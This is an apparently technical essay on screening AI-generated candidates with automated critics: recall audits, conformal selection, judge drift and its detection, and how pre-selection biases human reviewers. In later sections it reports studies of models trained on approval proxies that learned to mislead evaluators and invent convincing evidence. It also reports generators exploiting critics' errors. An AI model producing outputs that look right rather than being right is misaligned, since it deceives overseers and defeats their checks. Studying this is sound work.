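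The manual reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, not the whole collection. The sample contained more relevant documents than a random draw would have, so the organisers reweighted the results to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the rest. On a request about football and gambling, for example, the reviewers missed 51 relevant documents that Waterloo had found. Those 51 represented an estimated 1,273 documents in the full collection, or about 25 each.

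Even when people read everything, they can miss a lot. On one request, manual reviewers found only 25% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that reviewers had missed on two requests and judged 65% plainly relevant, 31% relevant under the lawyer's instructions, and only 4% debatable. On a request about destroying documents, one reviewer marked as irrelevant a message in which the writer said they would be "shredding" until 11. Comparing a screen with perfect human review therefore exaggerates how many good candidates are lost by using the screen.

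Lawyers also sample the documents they plan to discard. They call the share of relevant documents among the discards *elusion*, and it can be low even when many relevant documents have been missed. On an average request in this study, the computer-assisted teams handed over about 8,000 documents, about 6,800 of them relevant. If just 1% of the remaining 828,000 had been relevant, the teams would have missed about 8,300 relevant documents, and their recall would have been only 45%.

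### Medical literature and the decision to stop

Authors of systematic reviews in medicine try to find every study on a question, often by screening thousands of titles and abstracts. A missed study could change their conclusion, so they commonly set a required recall, such as 95%, and ask how much reading a ranking saves at that level. The usual measure is

work saved over sampling = share left unread − (1 − recall)

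The subtraction is there because anyone could leave 5% of the pool unread at random and still expect to find 95% of the studies.

In the running example, the screen leaves 88.6% of candidates unread with a recall of 80%. Reading at random would leave 20% unread at the same recall, so the screen saves people from reading 68.6% of the candidates. Under the normal model, they would have to read about 255 candidates instead of 114 to find 19 of the 20 good ones instead of 16. The saving would be about the same, 70%, but the three extra good candidates would take 141 more reviews, or 47 each, which is hardly better than the 50 each that reading at random takes.

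A team that reads down a ranking doesn't know how many good candidates remain, so it needs a rule for stopping. A common rule is to stop after a long run of candidates with no good ones. In the running example, the 50 candidates just below the cutoff would contain about 1.5 good ones on average, but there is about a one in five chance that they contain none. In that case, a team that stopped after 50 empty reviews would miss all 4 good candidates below the cutoff.

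A safer rule is to read a random sample of everything unread and stop only if the sample rules out more misses than the recall target allows. The share that has to be read is small in a large collection with many relevant studies, but large in a small pool with a few good candidates. A reviewer who has found 19 good candidates and wants 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% has to rule out two or more misses, which means reading a random 78% of the unread candidates and finding nothing good. With 1,900 found, the same reviewer has to rule out more than 100 misses, and finding nothing good in a random 3% is enough.

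### How generated candidates differ from documents

These lessons may not fully carry over to generated candidates. A missed email may be the only evidence of a crime, but a generator can often produce a good idea again, so a team may be able to accept lower recall. Regenerating the idea doesn't help if the critic rejects it every time for the same reason.

Proofs also take longer to judge than emails. Waterloo's reviewers averaged 22 seconds per document while they were still searching, and about 3 seconds once the model had ranked the documents. A reviewer can check 100 rejected emails quickly, but specialists could need months to check as many proofs. A proof team may have to combine small audits over a long period or settle for a rough estimate.

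Counts of good rejects are also harder to interpret. With a recall of 80%, the team has lost almost nothing if the 4 good rejects are near-copies of candidates that passed, but the loss is serious if all 4 use the only approach that would lead to further discoveries. An audit of generated candidates should therefore record what kind of candidate each good reject is, as well as how many there are.

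Finally, the lawyer in charge of a request can define relevance in written guidelines, and few of the missed documents were debatable. But reviewers of research ideas often disagree about whether a rejected idea was good, so a recall estimate depends on the judgment of the particular auditors.

### Setting a cutoff with a guarantee

*Conformal selection* uses labelled candidates to choose a cutoff that limits the share of passed candidates that are bad. Jin and Candès developed it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) for problems such as choosing which drugs to test in a laboratory.

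They first showed that an ordinary confidence level isn't enough. In one set of molecules, only 3% were active against HIV. Of the molecules that a model called active with 90% confidence, about 80% were inactive. At 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive. The confidence level was accurate on average over all the molecules, but the errors were concentrated among the selected ones, as they are in any screen with a low base rate.

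Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied the method to the output of language models. It has four steps:

1. People judge a random set of *n* candidates that nobody used to train the critic. This is the *calibration set*.
2. The critic scores both the calibration set and *m* new candidates.
3. Each new candidate gets a *p-value*, which is small if few bad calibration candidates scored as high:

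   *p* = (1 + number of bad calibration candidates with at least the same score) / (*n* + 1)

4. The team chooses the largest acceptable share of bad candidates, *α*, and sorts the new candidates by p-value. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *αk*/*m*, and passes those *k* candidates.

Suppose the calibration set has 499 candidates, and 3 of its bad ones score at least as high as a new candidate. The new candidate's p-value is (3 + 1)/(499 + 1) = 0.008. Among 1,000 new candidates, no more than about 8 bad ones should have a p-value of 0.008 or lower. If 40 candidates have p-values that low, at most about 8 of them, or 20%, should be bad, so a team with *α* = 20% can pass all 40.

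The guarantee holds for any critic, however poor, but only on average over many uses, not for every shortlist. It also requires the new candidates to be statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set. This condition fails if the calibration set contains only candidates that passed an earlier screen, or if the generator changes. A random audit sample from the whole pool can serve as the calibration set, so the same verdicts can both estimate recall and set the cutoff.

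The method limits the share of passing candidates that are bad, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. Gui, Jin and Ren tested it on answers to trivia questions with the limit, *α*, set to 5%. It passed about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the method can miss many good candidates because conformal p-values tend to be conservative, and it proposes an alternative.

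Gui, Jin and Ren found that a few hundred labelled answers were usually enough, but at least half of the answers in their trivia test were good. A team needs far more labels when good candidates are rare. With *n* calibration labels, the smallest p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so passing 10 of 1,000 candidates at *α* = 20% requires at least 499 labels. At *α* = 5%, it requires 1,999, about twice the number of candidates. The study also used automatic comparisons with known answers or radiologists' reports instead of new human verdicts.

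Jin and Candès note that a team can reverse the method to limit the share of good candidates among the rejects. This is useful when a wrong rejection is the greater danger, for example when a hospital uses a model to set aside low-risk patients. But it doesn't set a minimum recall. In the running example, a 1% limit would allow about 9 good candidates among the 886 rejects, so recall could be as low as 64%.

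### A hard cut or a ranking

A team can also use the critic's scores only to decide what people read first. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a legal review system that starts from a short query or a single relevant document. It retrieves the most promising documents, learns from the reviewers' verdicts and ranks the rest again, repeating this until people have read substantially all of the relevant ones. A document that scores low at the start can therefore move up later instead of being permanently removed by a single cutoff.

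Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, let experts override a language model's ranking. They were choosing guidelines, databases and software for an AI agent that helps clinicians interpret genetic tests, and had collected about 41,000 databases alone. The model scored most kinds of resource from 0 to 100 and sorted them into three tiers and an exclusion group. Eight experts then chose the final 105 resources. The tiers only set the order of review, so the experts could keep a lower-tier resource if it met a need that nothing else covered, or drop a top-tier one that duplicated another.

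For the 195 guidelines, the model wrote comments but gave no scores, because Zheng and colleagues worried that reviewers would rely on a number. Comments without scores are practical for 195 candidates but not for 41,000. Eight people are unlikely to have looked closely at most of the databases, so for those the ranking probably worked much like a hard cutoff.

Letting experts search the lower tiers is most useful when they know what the shortlist lacks. A critic that scores each database separately can't detect that the top 30 all cover the same diseases, but a clinician can notice this and look for databases that cover others. These searches can't replace a random audit, because they don't show how many good candidates the experts missed.

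## How the critic and the people it represents come apart over time

An audit measures a critic at one moment. Afterwards, the team may switch generators, the reviewers may change their minds about what counts as good, or the company that hosts the critic may replace it with a newer version. Any of these can cause *drift*, a growing gap between the critic's scores and the reference judgement.

### Four sources of drift

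- The candidates change. A critic has learned to reject clumsy proofs, and then a new generator writes wrong proofs in polished prose.
- People's standards change. Reviewers who used to welcome any valid proof get tired of obscure results and start asking for interesting ones.
- The critic changes. A provider updates the model, or someone on the team edits the prompt, and the same candidate gets a different score.
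- The critic represented the wrong people from the start. A team trains it on the verdicts of graduate students and uses it to choose proofs for senior specialists. This gap exists from the first day, though the team may not discover it until much later.

*PromptOps* (2026), a paper on maintaining automated judges, uses "judge drift" more narrowly, to mean that a judge stays the same while the cases or the policy it should apply change.

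The critic's average score, which teams often monitor, can stay constant in all four cases. Suppose a new generator lowers the critic's correlation with the reference judgement from 0.75 to 0.25 in the running example, without changing the spread of scores. The screen still passes 114 of 1,000 candidates, but these include only about 5 of the 20 good ones, instead of 16. A change in people's standards doesn't affect the average, because the critic has no information about their current opinions. A new version of the critic may raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average unchanged. And if the critic represented the wrong people from the start, there is no better period to compare the average with.

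### When the candidates change

OpenHands, which makes AI agents that write software, trained a critic to predict whether an agent's work would succeed. Earlier critics of this kind had learned from benchmark tasks, where unit tests show whether each attempt worked. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that in real sessions the developer's goals change along the way, and what matters is often whether the code survives review.

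In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided about 38,000 real conversations into 152,000 pieces of work. For 6% of these they knew whether developers had merged the resulting code into their project, and for 4% how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. A language model also labelled every piece for 24 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request or skipped testing.

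They measured each critic by its *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC for merged code | AUC for surviving code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.69 |

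The critic trained on benchmark runs ranked real sessions no better than chance. Training on real outcomes helped, but how much depended on the method used to turn the surviving share of code into a training label. The last row shows the range across three such methods, the best of which counted only complete survival as success.

The problem did not show up in F1, the score that combines precision and recall. For merged code, the benchmark-trained critic had an F1 of 0.85, and the critics trained on real outcomes had 0.86. The benchmark-trained critic scored this high by passing almost everything, because about three quarters of the test sessions ended in a merge.

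Even an AUC of 0.69 is modest. If the scores of good and bad candidates follow bell curves of equal width, a critic with that AUC would pass about 6 of the 20 good candidates in the running example.

The failure on real sessions also has more than one cause. Both the candidates and the definition of success were different, since code that passes unit tests isn't always code that a developer keeps. In another test, Wang and colleagues changed only the generator. They used benchmark tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. When a critic trained only on outcomes chose among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, its choices succeeded 7.0 percentage points more often than random ones. With attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, its choices succeeded 8.1 points less often than random ones. The best critic that had also learned the 24 features beat random choice by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6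 points with Opus, so it probably relied less on patterns specific to one generator.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied the same problem using questions with known answers, so the standard stayed fixed. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker generators, then tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge did worse on the newer answers. This is probably partly because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, however the judge was trained. But retraining on the newer answers consistently helped, so outdated training data was also part of the problem. Judges trained on newer answers still handled the older ones fairly well, and training on old answers and then on new ones gave the most balanced results.

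### When people's standards change

People often work out what they want while they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine professional developers used a tool for building automated graders. They set criteria and graded the outputs of a language model that extracted named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most entities.

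Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and doubt that more time would end it. The developers adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a generator that makes new kinds of mistakes would prompt new criteria. One developer admitted to marking an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. A critic trained on such marks would learn a standard the developer no longer held.

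Researchers found similar behaviour in later studies. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and the researchers asked whether people's standards had changed or whether they were fitting their criteria to a particular batch. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators' judgements of AI answers shifted over three rounds, and the evaluators reduced a detailed set of criteria to a few general impressions. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

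*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured how much scientists' opinions of research ideas change. Sixty-three scientists at Duke University rated ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each scientist rated one of the ideas both times, without being told it was a repeat. The average rating of the repeated ideas rose by 0.44 points on a scale of 0 to 10, which could be chance (the 95% interval is −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less stable. A scientist's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the scientist's opinion had changed. The weight scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same.

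Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose a new set of AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the scores of the unchanged ideas rose by more. The researchers conclude that the benefit of fitting the evaluator was temporary. However, the difference after correcting for that rise was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the evaluator may have had a lasting benefit too small to detect, or no benefit at any point. With ratings this noisy, a team would need about 155 repeated ratings for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a point.

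### When the critic changes

A team that uses a commercial model as its critic doesn't control how long the model stays available. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, a provider withdrew one model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. The study also predicted that models would change without notice, but its results refuted this. Unannounced changes may therefore be rarer than people fear, at least over a few months.

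Even announced model changes cause problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of successive model versions score the same research proposals with the same prompt, then compared each version's top 30%.

| New version | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% replaced | Excess over repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
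| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column excludes the turnover that occurs when the same version scores everything twice. This accounted for most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral, so the old critics' selections were already unstable.

Gemma's average shift of 0.11 could be chance, but the size and direction of the change depended on how human reviewers had rated the proposals. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the lowest-rated third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. This may well be an improvement, because it moves the scores towards the reviewers' ratings, but a team that saw only the average would not know that the shortlist had changed.

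The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made ranking them almost impossible. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and its defect lists still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone reading a few of its reviews would have noticed nothing wrong. It also scored code without this problem. Teams therefore have to test a new version on their own candidates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges. Zhang and Yang point out that only one of the upgrades it studied, from a very small model to a larger one, clearly improved accuracy.

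Editing the prompt changes the critic too. *PromptOps* warns that an edit that corrects known errors can create new ones in cases the critic used to get right. An edit can also have too little effect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the criteria for judging answers to medical questions, so a judge following them should have reversed every verdict. The judge reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on one model's answers and 32.2% on another's. Some of the machine-written reversed criteria may have been imperfect, but a team whose standards have changed can't assume that the critic will follow new instructions.

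### Whose judgement the critic learned

Groups of people have different preferences, so the choice of annotators affects what a critic learns. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence of this, including the PRISM project, which collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found them subjective and dependent on context. Another study it reviews found that changing the demographic mix of the annotators changed the trained model's behavior.

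Ready-made critics also represent some groups' opinions better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that reward models score highly with survey answers from different demographic groups. The order of the groups, from best to worst represented, was much the same for every model, so a team whose reviewers belong to a poorly represented group is unlikely to solve the problem by switching models.

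Teams usually combine annotators' verdicts by majority vote or averaging. Suppose 30% of the annotators would accept a candidate. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators would accept it 22% of the time, and a majority of 15 only 5% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label more reliable but also removes the minority's view more completely.

An average of the labels keeps some of the minority's view, but it gives more weight to groups that supplied more labels. It is therefore a poor guide if the eventual reviewers all come from a group that supplied few.

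*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Each post had only three annotators, so the study couldn't tell a difference in values from one person's misreading. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models can predict the majority well and still be systematically wrong about minority annotators. A high overall agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a critic suits every reviewer.

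### Updating a critic with fresh expert feedback

Training the generator on the critic's scores is the fastest way to change the candidates. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether occasional expert feedback could keep a critic useful during such training.

The experiments used two tasks. In one, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed AI safety project. In both, the critic was a copy of the model that did the writing. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans. It wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100.

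The version that updated the critic's prompt worked as follows:

1. The expert critiques a sample of the generator's current outputs, and a strong model turns the critiques into a rubric for the critic.
2. The generator trains on the critic's scores for 50 steps.
3. The expert scores about 100 new outputs.
4. If the expert's average score has not clearly fallen, training continues from step 2. If it has fallen, the generator has begun to exploit the critic's errors, and the process returns to step 1.

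In the other version, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the critic on the expert's critiques and repeated this at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps.

The achievable gain is the rise in the expert's score from training the generators directly on that score. It was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and took on the order of 100,000 expert evaluations. The table shows how much of that gain each method achieved and how many times fewer expert evaluations it needed.

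| Critic | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt updated with rubrics | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Updating the critic's prompt helped with stories but not with plans, where the original prompt did slightly better. Even for stories, almost all the gain came from the first update. After the generator had adapted to the critic, new instructions rarely restored the critic's ability to tell the generator's outputs apart. Putting five graded examples in the prompt mostly failed, although examples chosen separately for each story topic did about as well as rubrics. Asking the expert about the outputs that were hardest for the critic to judge worked no better than asking about outputs chosen at random.

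Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of critiques to start with, because training on a small number initially made the story critic worse. The form of the feedback also mattered. A story critic trained only on the expert's scores stopped being a useful guide within 200 training steps after every update, even though it had as much data as the best critic trained on critiques. Given the same amount of data, critics trained on written feedback alone did as well as critics trained on written feedback and scores. Teams should therefore ask reviewers for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

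With human experts, a team would probably need more samples than these counts suggest. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points out of 100. For the scientists at Duke, the figure was about 16 points, though they were judging something different. The noisier the scores, the more of them a team needs. Even the method that needed the fewest evaluations for stories used about 3,000. If a person took 15 minutes to read and critique each story, that would be 750 hours of work. Ye and Benton also tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

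Screening changes the candidates more slowly if the generator never trains on the critic's scores. The same approach applies, which is to collect human verdicts on the generator's current output and update the critic when they show it has become less useful.

### What to track

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that, during tests at Netflix, LLM judges assessed hundreds of thousands of AI-written recommendation messages a week, while people rated about 300. When agreement between the judges and the people falls too far, the system revises the judges' rubrics, and a person reviews the revision. The new ratings also join the set of labelled examples, which keeps it up to date.

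A single agreement figure doesn't reveal the cause of a fall, so a team needs several checks.

| Check | What a change points to |
|---|---|
| The critic scores a fixed set of old candidates again | The critic |
| People judge some of those old candidates again, without seeing their earlier verdicts | People's standards |
| People judge a random sample of new candidates | The candidates, if the first two checks show no change |
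| The team compares the critic with each group of reviewers separately | Whose judgement the critic represents |

A lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass could come from a worse generator or a stricter judge. Kong and colleagues treat it as a sign that the generator has got worse. Scoring old candidates again can show which has changed, because a new generator can't affect candidates that already exist.

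In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this check with 200 human-labelled examples, one of which the judge rescored after every five new items. The simulations were based on a real switch from one Gemini model to another that made the scores slightly more lenient. The check detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and 50 of 60 with summaries. With only 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each. The check needs no new human verdicts, so a larger set adds little to the running cost. Li notes that the old labels become a poor reference if people's standards change, so people also have to judge some old candidates again.

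Checking constantly can cause false alarms. When Li ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new score, it raised an alarm in 75% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like betting at fair odds that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. A team that raises an alarm only when the stake has grown 20-fold can check as often as it likes and keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

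Wang and colleagues also recommend watching the whole distribution of scores. A sudden change in its shape is a reason to investigate, but the critic can stop working without such a change.

### How many labels it takes

Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert evaluations to measure the correlation between critic and expert cleanly, and about 100 for each check on whether the expert's average score had fallen. A standard formula gives similar numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>2</sub>, a team needs two random samples, one from before and one from after, each containing about

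*n* = 3 + 2 × (2.8 / (artanh *r*<sub>1</sub> − artanh *r*<sub>2</sub>))²

rated candidates.

| Correlation falls from 0.5 to | Ratings needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 275 |
| 0.25 | 185 |
| 0 | 55 |

Unlike a collapse, a slow decline is therefore not easy to detect. At Netflix's rate of 300 ratings a week, collecting 1,000 ratings takes more than three weeks. In the running example, the screen saves only 886 reviews per pool, so a small team would have to spread 1,000 ratings over many pools. The delay may be acceptable, because a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 loses only about 2 more of the 20 good candidates in each pool. The ratings have to come from an audit sample of the whole pool. When few candidates are accepted, accept-or-reject verdicts provide less information than ratings on a scale.

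### When to retrain and when to stop

When a team knows a change is coming, such as a new generator or a new version of the critic, it can test for drift before switching. Zhang and Yang propose a test for new versions that takes about 200 calls to the model. If more than half the candidates get the same score, the team should not use the new version. If the old and new versions rank the candidates more differently than two runs of the same version would, the team should rescore everything or keep the old version. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, adjusting them is enough.

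The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing much of their own data, but later applied them unchanged to the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test indicated that the scores needed adjusting. In a larger set of proposals, 33% fell on opposite sides of the cutoff depending on which version scored them, and the adjustment reduced this to 19%.

If the candidates have changed, the team should label some of the new ones and continue training the critic on them. With only a few labels, it can try a new prompt, but it should compare it with the old one, given Ye and Benton's results for plans. If people's standards have changed, those people need to judge the old training examples again, because a critic trained on a mixture of old and new verdicts would learn a compromise. If the critic represents the wrong people, the team needs labels from the right ones. After any update, the team should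 test the critic on cases it used to get right.

A team should stop using the critic when reviewers find good candidates no more often in its shortlist than in a random sample of the pool. In the running example, ten shortlists contain 1,140 candidates, of which about 160 should be good. If reviewers find only about 23, a random sample of the same size would do as well. Stopping also makes sense when updates no longer help. Ye and Benton found it difficult to undo the damage once a generator had learned to exploit the critic, so a team in that position may have to return to an earlier version of the generator.

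Finally, even a critic that works well may not be worth maintaining if the team changes generators so often that people spend more time labeling new candidates than the critic's screening saves them.

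## How pre-selection changes the human review

A team can tolerate a mediocre critic if the people who review its shortlist catch the bad candidates it passes. Reviewers may miss these candidates because they make the same mistakes as the critic, or because they judge a candidate differently once a machine has selected it.

### When the critic and the reviewer share mistakes

Suppose the critic accepts 10% of bad candidates, and so does the reviewer. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of bad candidates. If the same candidates fool both, both accept 10%, and the review removes nothing. For the cases in between, let *f* be the share of bad candidates that each accepts and *c* the correlation between their verdicts on bad candidates. Then

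share that both accept = *f*² + *cf*(1 − *f*)

In the running example, 16 good and 98 bad candidates pass the critic. The table assumes that the reviewer accepts all the good ones.

| Correlation | Share of the 98 that the reviewer accepts | Bad candidates accepted | Good share of what the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 36 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 54 | 23% |
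| 1 | 100% | 98 | 14% |

If the team tested this reviewer on randomly chosen bad candidates, the result would be 10% in every row, so a useful test has to use bad candidates that the critic passed.

A critic trained on people's verdicts is likely to learn their oversights too. If those people were in a hurry, a critic that predicted their verdicts perfectly would pass exactly the bad candidates that a hurried review misses. The final review then helps only if the reviewers are more careful, or know more, than the people who supplied the labels.

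Two readers' errors can overlap a good deal. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked mammograms that another radiologist or an AI system had already marked. The second reader raised a false alarm 51% of the time when the first had also raised one, but only 6% of the time when the first had correctly found nothing. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.5. The second readers also missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed, but only 13 of the 316 that the first had found. The errors probably overlap both because some mammograms are harder to read than others and because the first reader's marks swayed the second.

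AI judges from different companies also share mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 among three such judges when they assessed wrong answers to mathematics problems.

Selection makes shared mistakes more common among the candidates that people see. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact rule for best-of-*n* selection. Let *g* be 1 for candidates with a particular flaw and 0 for the rest, and let *U* be the share of the generator's output that scores no higher than the candidate. Then

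change in the flawed share = *n* × Cov(*g*, *U*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

Suppose 5% of the proofs in the pool are elegant but wrong, and the critic ranks them evenly throughout its top fifth because the people who trained it liked elegance. If the critic picks the highest-scoring proof out of every 10, about 22% of its picks are elegant but wrong.

Reviewers should know how many attempts came before the one they are reading. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automated verifier had passed. As the number of attempts needed went up, the share of wrong answers rose from 28% to 35% and then 49%.

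### Outputs optimised for approval

The main early experiment on this danger used training rather than selection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on proxies for human approval, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

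| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, critic trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, critic trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

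Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and false acceptances rose much less.

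Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that study's code. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and it never gave the critic the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. When they repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the human study or repair the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

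Wen's team argued that such cuts are common in practice, in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique. They had withheld the passage from the critic on purpose, to imitate reviewers with no time to check a long text. That defence applies to many screens, because their critics are trained on labels that people made in a hurry. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading outputs, but people did accept more of the wrong outputs, whatever made them convincing.

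In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied selection without training. AI advisers argued about a story that the judge couldn't read, and a model picked the most persuasive of several arguments. Stronger selection made an AI judge less accurate when there was a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time, but more accurate when two advisers argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 78% of the time with one adviser and 88% with two.

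Zhou found a similar effect in code. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and chose the one it rated best. This selection raised the true success rate only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between the model's approval rate and the true success rate grew from 20 percentage points for a single program to 59 for the chosen one. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the same model chose and approved the programs. Neither experiment measured how often people accept wrong candidates as selection gets stronger, which is what a screening team most needs to know.

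### Knowing what the machine decided

People also tend to follow a machine's verdict when they can see it, even if they would have judged correctly without it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

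| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, who presented them as the work of a new AI product, so the error rate was artificial.

Experience protected radiologists better against false AI findings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of readings rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced radiologists but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

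Sossavi and colleagues found more scepticism. When first readings were equally right or wrong, second readers were about twice as likely to reach the correct decision if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. Telling second readers which of the two had gone first raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. These radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures beforehand, whereas Dratsch's had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may explain much of the contrast. Scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

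### When good or bad candidates become rare

Screening changes what reviewers expect to find, even if they never see a score. People miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

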